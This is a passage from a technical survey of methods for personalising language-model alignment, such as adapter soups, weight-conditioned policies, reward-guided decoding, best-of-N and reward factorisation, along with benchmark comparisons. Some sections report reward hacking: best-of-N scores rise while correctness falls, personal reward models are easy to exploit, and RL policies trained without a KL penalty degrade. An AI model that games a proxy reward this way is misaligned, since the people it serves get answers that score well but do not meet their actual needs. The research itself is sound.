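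Personalized Soups avoids the hardest cases because each combination takes only one option from each pair, so it never mixes the concise policy with the informative one. A user who wanted answers of medium length would need that mixture. Averaging also dilutes each preference, because the weights add up to one. In an equal mixture of ten policies, each adapter's changes shrink to a tenth of their original size. Merging policies from 20 training runs, instead of doing 1,024 separate runs, might therefore produce rather bland models.

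Later comparisons are mixed. In *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), which rescales scores to between 0 and 1, a policy trained specifically for weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on humour scored 0.83, while an averaged policy scored 0.68. On a summarising task with the same split between two other rewards, the averaged policy scored higher, 0.62 to 0.57. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the training so that separately learned updates combine more smoothly, and reports a wider choice of trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity.

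### Policies that take the weights as input

Another approach is to train one policy that receives the desired weights along with the prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that write the weights into the prompt from methods that use them to alter the model's parameters.

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) tests LambdaMix, a recent example of parameter conditioning, on models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. Like a soup, LambdaMix has one adapter per objective, but it trains them together. At each step, the algorithm picks a set of weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and mixes the adapters in those proportions. The mixed policy writes a group of answers, and the reward models score each answer for both qualities.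 The algorithm rescales the two sets of scores separately, combines them using the same weights, and updates both adapters. The adapters thus learn from answers that mixtures produced, whereas a soup's policies are trained separately and then merged.

After this one run, a user can change the weights without further training. On a 9-billion-parameter model, moving the helpfulness weight across its range changed the average helpfulness score by 1.93 points, compared with only 0.30 when the weights were in the prompt instead. At equal weights, LambdaMix beat all ten separately trained policies on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It also offered a better overall set of trade-offs than every merging method on two tasks, although on one of the four models, a system that routes between separately trained adapters did better at the helpfulness task. These are strong results, but each task had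 only two objectives, and automatic scorers, not people, graded the answers.

### Guiding the choice of each word

Reward-guided generation leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts its choice of each token as it writes. This requires a reward model that can score a single next token, where an ordinary one scores a finished answer. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, describe a reward model that is itself a small language model, trained on preference pairs, whose probability for each token serves as the reward. With one quality, the system chooses the next token according to:

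P(token) ∝ P_policy(token) × P_reward(token)^(α/β)

The user's weight for the quality is α, and a larger β keeps the result closer to the original policy. With several qualities, the formula has one such factor for each.

Suppose that after two sentences the policy gives a 40% chance to ending the answer and 60% to continuing, while a reward model for brevity gives 80% and 20%. If α and β are both 1, the products are 0.32 and 0.12, so the answer ends there 73% of the time. If the user lowers α to 0.5, this falls to 57%.

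An earlier system, GenARM, had to run a separate reward model for each quality at every token. PARM replaces them with a single reward model that takes the weights as input, and *UniARM* (2026) takes the same approach. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 65-billion-parameter policy. If computation is proportional to size, that adds about a tenth to the computation for each token, while three separate reward models would add about a third. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) adapts the idea to individuals by favouring tokens to which a model fine-tuned for one user assigns a higher probability than the original model does.

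### Best-of-N with a user's own reward model

Best-of-N with each user's own reward model needs no access to the policy's parameters or token probabilities, so a developer can use it with a commercial model that only returns text.

However, it can only choose from the answers the policy writes. If 5% of those answers are as short as a user wants, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of including at least one, and a batch of 64 has a 96% chance.

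The personal reward model makes a difference. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared a personalised ranking model with four general reward models on nine datasets, measuring how much the text each model selected overlapped with a reference. With 64 candidates, the personalised model did best on all nine datasets, beating the best general model by 0.010 to 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. On four datasets, it improved little beyond 16 to 32 candidates.

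Generating more answers can also do harm. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested the method on school mathematics problems and found that the reward model's score kept rising with N while the proportion of correct answers peaked and then fell. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a well-chosen N is optimal for winning pairwise comparisons, under mild conditions on both models. Their proof covers only whether answers are preferred, and an audience may also need them to be correct, as with the mathematics problems. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) points out that a personal reward model may be particularly easy to exploit because it learns from so little feedback.

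### What each method costs

The table assumes k qualities or preferences.

| Method | Training | Models kept | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per set of weights | One run per set | One policy or adapter per set | One answer |
| Averaged parameters | One run per preference | One adapter per preference | One answer, after a merge for each new combination |
| Policy that takes weights (LambdaMix) | One run over many weightings | k adapters | One answer, after mixing the adapters |
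| Guidance by separate reward models | k reward models | Policy and k reward models | k + 1 models run at every token |
| Guidance by one reward model (PARM) | One reward model | Policy and one reward model | Two models run at every token |
| Best-of-N | One reward model per user, or a shared one adjusted to the user | Policy and reward model | N answers and N scores |

Counting training runs can mislead, because runs differ in length. *UC-MOA* (2025) measured training time and found that averaging was still among the slowest methods to train, along with separate training for each set of weights. Memory use also depends on how many people use the system at once. Two users with different combinations of preferences need two merged models, or two sets of adapters, whereas reward-guided generation, like best-of-N, can serve both from the same policy.

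One ordinary training run is probably enough for a single group of readers with settled preferences. A service that lets many users adjust a few qualities has more reason to use a policy that takes preference weights as input, since it needs training only once and each answer takes about as much compute as before. Best-of-N makes most sense for short answers, or when the developer cannot alter the policy. Adapting its reward model need not take much data. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, adapted a shared reward model to new preferences with 50 examples.

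All of these methods require the user's preferences as input. Jang and colleagues supplied the preferences themselves, as one-line descriptions. Few people could say whether they want brevity weighted at 0.3 or 0.4, so a practical system would have to infer the weights from the answers users choose.

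## Reward factorisation: learning one person's preferences from a few choices

Reward factorisation treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions that everyone shares, and infers a user's weights from the answers they choose. Training a separate reward model for one person takes hundreds of comparisons, but once the base functions exist, only a handful of weights must be estimated for a new user.

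Three research groups proposed this in 2025 under different names. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, called their version PReF. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, called theirs low-rank reward modelling, and Barreto and colleagues called the base functions reward features. All three use essentially the same formula:

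r(x, y, u) = Σₖ wₖ(u) · φₖ(x, y)

Here φₖ(x, y) is the score that base function k gives to answer y to prompt x, and wₖ(u) is the weight of that function for user u. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two answers' totals into the probability that the user prefers one to the other. Unlike in Fine-Grained RLHF, both the scored qualities and their weights come from people's choices.

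### Updating the weights after one choice

Suppose there are two base functions, one for brevity and one for worked steps, and a pupil's current weights for them are 1 and 2.

| | Brevity | Worked steps | Total with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9 |

B leads by 0.6, so the model predicts that the pupil will choose B with probability 0.65. The pupil picks A. The system can correct the weights with one step of gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network:

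new weights = old weights + step size × (1 − predicted probability of the chosen answer) × (base scores of the chosen answer − base scores of the other)

The predicted probability of A was 0.35, so the middle factor is 0.65. A scores 0.6 higher than B for brevity and 0.6 lower for worked steps. With a step size of 1, the brevity weight rises by 0.39 to 1.39, and the weight on worked steps falls by the same amount to 1.61. The probability of B drops to 0.53. A second step on the same choice would make A the predicted choice, with a probability of 0.56.

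Since the base functions stay fixed, fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression, which a computer can solve almost instantly. But if every choice so far points the same way, larger weights always fit the data better, and the best-fitting weights would be infinitely large. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for large weights.

### Learning the base functions from many people

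In practice, the system has to find base functions that explain the choices of a large group, without being told that brevity and worked steps are the qualities that matter. Bose and colleagues trace the idea to collaborative ranking, which predicts a person's preferences among many items from a few of their own comparisons and the comparisons of others.

Preference data can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers, where each cell records which answer that person prefers. The larger of the two datasets in the PReF experiments had about 1,500 users and 2,262 pairs, but only about 3% of the 3.4 million cells contained a choice. If six base functions are enough to explain everyone's preferences, then six weights per person and six numbers per pair describe the whole table. That makes about 22,600 numbers to estimate, and 110,000 choices are enough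 to do so.

A neural network has to compute the base scores from the text, because a stored list of scores for known pairs wouldn't cover a new answer. The simplest design in *LoRe* replaces the final layer of an existing reward model, which outputs one score, with a layer that outputs several. Training then adjusts the base functions and all the users' weights together.

This is harder than fitting one user's weights, because both factors are unknown and training can settle on a poor solution. Shenfeld and colleagues got more consistent results by starting training from a singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table as the product of smaller ones.

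The solution isn't unique either. Doubling a base function and halving everyone's weight for it leaves every prediction unchanged, as does mixing several base functions and adjusting the weights to compensate. The learned functions therefore don't have clear meanings. To interpret them, Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers at the two extremes of each main direction in the base scores and asked what separated them. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which matched traits they had built into the data.

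### Choosing what to ask a new user

The pupil's choice of A over B is compatible with very different tastes. Weights of 1 for brevity and 0 for worked steps describe someone who cares only about brevity. Weights of 5 and 4 describe someone who wants both, and weights of 0 and −1 describe someone who dislikes worked steps. All three predict A with probability 0.65, because only the gap between the two weights matters for this pair.

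A pair in which one answer scores 0.5 higher on both brevity and worked steps would separate these three people, because their predicted probabilities of choosing that answer are 62%, 99% and 38%. Another pair in which one answer is briefer and the other has more worked steps would not separate them.

PReF looks for such pairs automatically. It measures the uncertainty of a pair as:

uncertainty = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

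The list d contains the differences between the two answers' base scores, and the matrix H summarises what the user's earlier choices have revealed. The formula's result is large when the answers differ in a way that earlier questions have not tested. After the choice between A and B, the result is largest for a pair in which one answer has more of both qualities. PReF then generates two answers whose differences match that pattern as closely as possible and asks the user to choose between them. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

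*LoRe* reduces the ambiguity by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Only the first of the three descriptions above satisfies this rule. However, the model cannot represent someone who dislikes a quality unless another base function rewards its absence. Barreto and colleagues consider this a slight loss of flexibility.

### A test with 28 volunteers

For their test with real people, Shenfeld and colleagues used base functions learned entirely from 84 simulated users. Each simulated user had two traits, such as a liking for concise answers and a liking for humorous ones. GPT-4o played each user and chose one answer from each of 100 pairs.

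The 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in scientific and technical fields. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, with a pair of answers to each. PReF selected the first 15 pairs and used the volunteer's choices to fit the weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalised revision. PReF made the revision by rewriting the default in many styles and keeping the version that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. The volunteers did not know that the two halves of the test had different purposes.

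The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. (The paper's abstract mentions ten choices per user, but this test used 15.) The interval excludes 50%, so the preference is probably real, but it is less certain that personalisation caused it. Every personalised answer was a revision, while every default was a first draft. No volunteer compared a revision made for them with one made for somebody else, which would have shown how much the fitted weights contributed.

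Results also varied between volunteers, some of whom almost always chose the personalised answer while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base functions covered only a few traits, which may not have included any that would improve on the default for some people.

A separate experiment compared PReF with telling the model what the user wants. It used PRISM, a dataset of conversations and preferences from people in many countries, who had also written their own instructions for a chatbot. Simulated versions of these people preferred answers that followed the instructions to unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. They preferred PReF's answers to unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Choices may therefore reveal more than self-descriptions do. However, a language model both made the simulated users' choices and judged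 the answers, so PReF may partly have learned that model's tendencies.

### How many raters, and how many choices

Base functions can only reflect the tastes of the people who supplied the training data. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error for the whole population. When there are m raters who each judge n pairs, and m is large, this limit is roughly proportional to:

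√[(W/n + B) / m]

W measures how much the error varies across one rater's examples, and B measures how much the average error varies between raters. Collecting more examples from each rater reduces only the W term, so reducing B/m requires more raters.

Suppose W and B are equal and a developer can pay for 10,000 comparisons. Hiring 10,000 raters for one comparison each gives a limit about seven times smaller than hiring 100 raters for 100 each. This result applies only loosely to reward factorisation, because one choice per person cannot show which tastes tend to go together. But it is a good reason not to rely on a few very productive raters.

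The experiments used simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or proportion of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different users. The team trained base functions on 60 of them, then measured how well the model predicted the choices of 500 others.

| Choices from each new user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
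| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A shared reward model, which used no choices from the new users, was right 62.6% of the time, so personalising with five choices or fewer made predictions worse. In the PReF simulations, five choices were enough for personalisation to beat a shared model, probably because those users had only two traits each. How many questions a real person would have to answer depends on how complicated people's tastes are, which can't be determined from either simulation.

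Accuracy also rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100, which agrees with the theory. However, the team lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement.

Recording who made each choice was essential. When Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices, then refitted only its final layer to ten choices from each new user, accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as without refitting. The model had apparently learned features that explain average preferences but not the differences between people. A developer who has discarded the raters' identities therefore cannot easily add this kind of personalisation later.

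### Better starting weights

The pupil's starting weights of 1 and 2 were arbitrary, but with so few choices to learn from, they strongly affect the result. Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, learns good starting weights.

During training, the method treats each known user as if they were new. It adjusts the weights by one step using a tenth of the user's choices, much as in the worked example, and tests the adjusted weights on the user's other choices. It then changes the shared starting weights and the base functions so that the same procedure would predict those choices better. Users whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in this update, which is meant to stop the majority from dominating.

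On PRISM, the method predicted 65.2% of new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for a shared reward model. Part of this small gain came from a newer underlying reward model, since the method predicted 64.9% with the older one. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, where each new user supplied 50 choices, the method scored 69.6% and the shared model 67.8%.

The method's accuracy was only about 38% for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst. Chance must explain some of these results, since each person had few test comparisons and the group was chosen for its low scores. Still, the extra emphasis on difficult users, which was meant to help this group, raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

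### Base functions that differ from one another

Reweighting the base functions achieves nothing if they all give each answer the same score, because shifting weight from one to another leaves the total unchanged. Wang and colleagues found nearly this problem in a mixture of experts, a reward model in which several small scoring functions, called experts, share one underlying network. A router sets each expert's weight according to the prompt, so one expert can count most for mathematics and another for cooking.

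The training objective includes three additional terms. One encourages the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, another encourages it to use all the experts across many prompts, and the third penalises experts whose scores rise and fall together. In a controlled test, the average correlation between experts fell from 0.59 to 0.01.

Wang and colleagues adapted the model to a new preference by freezing these sparse experts and changing only the router. They tried this on seven preferences, including humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness. With 50 examples of each preference, average accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%. The same model without the three extra terms gained only 9.6 points. Five examples were enough for a gain of 14 points.

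The improvement is so large partly because the unadapted model did worse than chance on several of these preferences. It had learned what people generally like, and a preference for the funnier answer often conflicts with that. On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users whose tastes are closer to the average, adaptation gained only 2.5 points. The extra terms also lowered accuracy on general preferences by about one point.

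### User embeddings

Some earlier methods adapt a reward model to individuals without shared base functions. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) proposed P-RLHF, which gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that the reward model or the policy receives together with the text. The embeddings and the model are trained together. The numbers can therefore affect the result in more complicated ways than weights in a sum, but they are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with a 6-billion-parameter model, and the personalised versions matched individual preferences better than a shared one. A person who was not in the training data gets a generic embedding, and therefore an unpersonalised answer. In this form, P-RLHF suits a fixed group of known users better than a service that people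 join every day.

### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning, which makes new users easier to handle. An encoder, a neural network, reads a few of the user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over hidden variables that represent the user's tastes. The reward model then scores answers using a value drawn from that distribution. A new user requires only one pass through the encoder, with no further training, and a wide distribution indicates that the system should ask more questions. Poddar and colleagues report 10–25% better performance than earlier methods on language tasks with conflicting preferences. But Barreto and colleagues point out that one of the main tests used the same four simulated raters for training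 and evaluation, so it did not show how well the encoder handles users it was not trained on.

Poddar and colleagues also identify a problem with scale that affects reward factorisation too. Comparisons show which answer a person prefers but are a poor guide to how large the scores should be. Weights of 10 and 20 rank every pair of answers exactly as weights of 1 and 2 do. In reinforcement learning, however, scores ten times as large have the same effect as a KL penalty ten times weaker, so the policy would change much more for one user than for another with identical tastes. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the raw scores with bounded ones, based on how likely an answer is to win a comparison.

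### What a few choices leave out

A system that has seen five choices normally has to act on one set of weights, although many others would fit almost as well. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorisation methods for relying on a single set and proposes tracking the uncertainty in each user's weights. PReF estimates uncertainty when it chooses questions, but then scores answers with a single best guess. A cautious system could stay close to the shared reward until it had enough evidence to depart from it. According to the figures from Barreto and colleagues, this would have worked better for anyone who had made only five choices.

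The system cannot learn a preference that the base functions don't cover, however many questions the user answers. Suppose a reader wants every claim to come with a source, and no base function responds to sources. Two answers that differ only in sourcing get equal base scores, so any set of weights gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If sourced answers are also longer, the fitted weights may wrongly favour length. Adding base functions makes such gaps less likely, but each one adds another weight to estimate. With 40 choices per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six functions.

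Base functions learned from preferences also leave out benefits that aren't reflected in people's choices, such as how much a pupil learns. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can add functions for agreed qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could also keep the weights on those functions fixed, so that a user who keeps choosing confident but false answers doesn't lower the weight on accuracy.

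A reward learned from very little data is also easier to exploit. Suppose a user has twice chosen a 100-word answer over a 300-word one, which has raised their brevity weight. If the base function keeps rising as answers get shorter, a five-word answer will score even higher, although the user has never seen one and might hate it. The base function could peak at 100 words, but it would then do so for every user. Bose and colleagues describe another design that gives each user an ideal point and scores an answer by its distance from that point, so the preferred length could vary between users.

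How serious this is in practice remains unclear. The experiments in *One Adapts to Any* used the reward only to predict choices, not to produce answers. Barreto and colleagues used best-of-N with reward models fitted to 30 choices. The advantage of these models over a shared reward model kept growing up to 40 candidates, with no sign of exploitation. But reinforcement learning optimises for high scores much more strongly than choosing among 40 ordinary answers does. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies for two preferences. The policy trained on a reward adapted to creativity won 53% of comparisons with one trained on the unadapted reward and lost 45.5%, and its overall quality did not fall.

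## Two tests of whether personalised reward models work

Most of the evidence for personalised reward models comes from the researchers who designed them. Two studies compared many methods, and their results seem to conflict. Dong and colleagues tested eight methods and found that the best ones predicted individual users' choices far more accurately than a shared reward model did. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models designed for personalisation mostly did worse than general ones.

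### How much there is to personalise

Dong and colleagues used three datasets. One contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The other two have simulated users, eight from PersonalLLM and six with deliberately opposed tastes from the Personalized Soups data. Before testing any method, the team measured how much the users in each dataset disagreed.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which anyone disagreed | Pairs on which at least 30% opposed the majority | Share of each user's choices that a majority vote matched |
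|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Personalized Soups | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

They counted a user as a minority if the majority vote matched fewer than half of that user's choices. Only PersonalLLM had such a user, and the majority vote matched 33% of that user's choices.

Personalisation is worthwhile only if users disagree with each other and each user is consistent. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and how consistently individual users choose. If a shared model predicts 70% of choices and people would repeat only 75% of their own, personalisation can add about five percentage points, however much people differ.

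### Which methods predicted users' choices

The table shows how often each method predicted the user's choice when it had the most training data. The largest training sets had 35,000 preference pairs for the Reddit summaries, 100,000 for PersonalLLM and 50,000 for Personalized Soups, so every user supplied thousands of choices.

| Method | Reddit summaries | PersonalLLM | Personalized Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
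| General reward model, no further training | 65% | 62% | 51% |
| One shared reward model | 64% | 74% | 49% |
| Shared model that sees the user's ID | 61% | 72% | 50% |
| Language model shown three similar past choices | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Variational preference learning | 64% | 74% | 62% |
| Group preference optimisation | 59% | 81% | 51% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 62% | 86% | 80% |
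| User embeddings (P-RLHF) | 68% | 88% | 86% |

Group preference optimisation adds a small network that learns, from many users, how to predict a person's choices from a few examples.

Dong and colleagues report that methods differed by up to 36% where users disagreed strongly. This is the percentage-point difference on Personalized Soups between user embeddings and a shared model that is given the user's ID. They also report that learning from everyone's data gained up to 6% over training a separate model for each person. This is the difference between the last two rows for both Personalized Soups and the Reddit summaries.

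Both advantages depended on having plenty of data. With only 1,000 pairs from Personalized Soups, user embeddings scored 55% and separate models scored 74%. When users have opposite tastes, a model that learns from all of them must first learn to tell them apart, and 1,000 pairs were apparently too few for that.

In this comparison, only the Reddit summary data contains choices by real people, and the gains there were modest. User embeddings beat the shared model by four points and a general reward model by three points, though the general model had not been trained on these people's choices.

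Averages also hide how a method treats unusual users. In PersonalLLM's per-user results, the shared model predicted only 35% of the minority user's choices, which is worse than guessing. User embeddings reached 57% for the minority user but between 83% and 95% for the other seven. A separate reward model did better, at 71%, because nobody else's choices affected it. Group preference optimisation did best, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two other users. Variational preference learning had the same scores as the shared model for all eight users, which suggests that it had not learned to tell them apart.

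### Adapting to a new user

Dong and colleagues also tested adaptation to new PersonalLLM users with 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs. User embeddings and separate models do not directly support this, so the team tried two substitutes. One used the reward model of the most similar known user, and the other fine-tuned the shared model on the new user's choices.

| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
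|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no adaptation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Most similar user's model | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, fine-tuned | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Group preference optimisation | 83% | 85% | 85% |

With 30 choices, group preference optimisation came close to the limit of 85% set by a separate reward model trained on a user's full data. But it scored no better than chance on Personalized Soups and did worse than the shared model on the Reddit summaries. Its success may depend on how PersonalLLM constructs its users.

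### The loss of safety and general ability

Dong and colleagues tested whether personalisation damages a reward model by taking one that already did well on RewardBench and training it further on each dataset. They then repeated the RewardBench test, which includes pairs of answers where the better one is safer and pairs where the better one has correct reasoning. They report that safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax".

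| Safety / reasoning accuracy | Reddit summaries | PersonalLLM | Personalized Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% / 84% | 92% / 84% | 92% / 84% |
| One shared reward model | 87% / 83% | 83% / 75% | 70% / 58% |
| Shared model that sees the user's ID | 93% / 83% | 83% / 75% | 70% / 54% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 93% / 84% | 88% / 83% | 82% / 77% |

The largest falls were somewhat more than 20 points, but they did not occur in the most personalised models. On Personalized Soups, the shared model, which treats everyone alike, lost 22 points for safety and 26 for reasoning. The model that sees the user's ID lost about as much, but it predicted choices no better than chance, so it had not learned to use the ID. Separate reward models lost 10 points for safety and 7 for reasoning.

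The name "personalization tax" is therefore slightly misleading, because the damage seems to come from further training on contradictory choices that have little to do with safety or reasoning. A shared model trained on users with opposed tastes loses general ability without learning anything about those tastes. Separate models also lost general ability, but in this experiment their accuracy on users' choices rose from 51% to 66%.

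Scores fell mainly for the simulated users. For the real people who compared Reddit summaries, the separate models' scores did not fall, and only the shared model's safety score fell noticeably. Dong and colleagues give one figure per dataset, so it is unclear whether scores fell more for minority users' models than for others. They also give no safety or reasoning scores for user embeddings, variational preference learning or group preference optimisation, so the most accurate method's effect on those scores is unknown. RewardBench tests only whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher, and a policy trained against a reward model whose scores fell might behave better or worse than those scores suggest.

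### How Personalized RewardBench constructs its pairs

Ma and colleagues wanted pairs of answers in which both were good but only one suited the person asking. They started from LaMP-QA, Salemi and Zamani's 2025 dataset of questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. According to *P-GenRM* (2026), each question comes with a detailed account of what the person needed. A language model extracted criteria from these accounts and human annotators checked them, giving a rubric of about five points per question.

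For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. In one example, about a problem at work, the rubric included communication with a supervisor. The answer that followed it encouraged the person to arrange a structured conversation, while the other focused on technical issues. A reward model passes if it gives a higher score to the answer that followed the rubric.

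Five annotators rated all the answers from 1 to 5, and the team rewrote those with problems. Answers that followed the rubric averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the user's criteria, and answers that avoided it averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The answers that avoided the rubric also scored lower for general quality. On questions about society, for instance, they averaged 4.30 for helpfulness, compared with 4.97 for those that followed it. Ma and colleagues are therefore not quite right to conclude that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user. The annotators had not asked the questions themselves, so their ratings confirm that the answers match the rubrics but not that the users would have agreed.

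### How reward models scored

Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, choosing correctly 75.94% of the time on lifestyle questions. When it was given the rubric, it chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time, so the pairs are easy to judge when the model is told what the user wanted.

In this main comparison, the models saw only the question and the answers. Most general reward models averaged between 64% and 71%, although one might expect 50% without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that personal criteria overlap with general good sense, since almost anyone with a problem at work might benefit from talking to their supervisor. The differences in general quality probably helped too.

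The style of some answers may have revealed which kind they were. A simple classifier that saw only how often an answer used words such as "the" and "of" could tell the two kinds apart 61% to 65% of the time. Unlike the reward models, it had the advantage of training on answers from this test. Rewording every answer changed the accuracy of six general reward models by no more than about two points, so they apparently relied little on phrasing.

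Ma and colleagues also trained five reward models themselves. Four used methods designed for personalisation, and the fifth, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, served as a baseline. Among the personalisation methods, PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users, and SynthesizeMe writes a short description of each user from their past choices. The table shows the models' scores, averaged over the three subjects, with and without a user profile.

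| Method | 8 billion parameters, no profile | 8 billion, with profile | 3 billion, no profile | 3 billion, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 59.2% | 61.1% | 70.4% | 68.5% |
| Group preference optimisation | 64.3% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 66.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.2% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 56.3% |
| PAL | 49.9% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 52.7% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.2% | 59.9% | 69.3% | 67.1% |

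The first column contains the paper's main results for these methods. Fifteen of the 17 general reward models did better than all five methods, and PAL did no better than chance. But the models had no user profile when they got these scores, which is an odd way to judge methods meant to use information about the user.

Supplying the profile raised most scores for the larger model, including PAL's by over five points, but it made three of the five methods worse for the smaller model. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model without a profile had the best average in the table.

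General reward models also did worse when Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions directly to the prompt. These models had learned to score answers to a single question, and a list of old questions doesn't specify how to judge answers to a new one. A planner, a language model trained to predict the rubric from the question and the profile, worked better. Giving the predicted rubric to the reward model removed the drop in performance and often made the model more accurate than it was without a profile. A user's history therefore seems to contain useful information, but a reward model needs help applying it to the next question.

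### Whether accuracy predicts better answers

A reward model that ranks prepared answers well may still be a poor guide for a policy. Ma and colleagues tested this with six general reward models and a small policy with half a billion parameters. They used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers and, separately, to train the policy by reinforcement learning. An LLM judge then graded the resulting answers against the users' rubrics.

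The paper reports that scores on Personalized RewardBench predicted these results better than scores on earlier tests did. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for the trained policies. With six models, a correlation would need to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The least accurate of the six reward models came second on both tasks. These figures do not support the paper's description of accuracy on the test as a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

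The reinforcement learning runs also had no KL penalty to limit reward hacking. Two of the six trained policies satisfied the rubrics less often than the untrained policy. Best-of-N with each of the six reward models improved on the untrained policy.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found a similarly weak connection between reward model accuracy and output quality in reward-guided generation. In one experiment, a model wrote titles for researchers' abstracts, and the team compared them with the researchers' own titles. Reward models that differed by 20 points in accuracy led to almost equally good titles. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples of the researcher's preferences in the prompt worked better than using any of the personalised reward models.

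### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Dong and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn a known person's preferences from thousands of choices. Personalized RewardBench instead has one question per person and no record of that person choosing between answers, so a reward model has to infer what an unfamiliar person wants from the question and, at most, a list of their earlier questions.

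Few personalised methods can do this without changes. PAL normally learns a set of weights for each known user, so Ma and colleagues replaced these with a network that predicts the weights from the profile. Variational preference learning normally takes a user's choices as input, but here it took a description instead. A poor score for one of these adapted versions is weak evidence against the original method.

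The training data were also limited. Ma and colleagues trained the personalised models on a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduced this set, which has 1,338 preference pairs, with a median of seven per person. Dong and colleagues also found that sharing data across users could fail at that scale.

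The two tests conflict less than their main findings suggest, because the two most accurate methods in the study by Dong and colleagues were not in the other test. Only variational preference learning and group preference optimisation were in both, and neither method reliably beat a shared model in either test.

Rezk and colleagues tested the same methods on two sets of real choices. For new users with 100 comparisons of Reddit summaries each, PAL predicted 87% of choices, LoRe 83% and a shared model 74%. On PRISM, where each new user had about 15 choices, the shared model scored 78% and every personalised model did worse. The datasets differ in other ways, but these results are consistent with personalisation needing more than a handful of choices. The one-point gain on PRISM in *One Adapts to Any* suggests that personalisation can help slightly even with few choices.

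### Real and simulated preferences

PRISM and PersonalLLM show why it is hard to tell whether personalised reward models work. PRISM has real people but little data on each. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,500 participants from 75 countries answered a survey, wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave, and then talked to language models. At the start of each conversation, they rated up to four answers to the same prompt. According to *PEARL* (2026), no other public dataset combines such ratings with a survey of the same users. But the median participant provides only 22 preference pairs once researchers select the conversations suitable for personalisation. The answers are also short, because the models were instructed to stay under 50 words.

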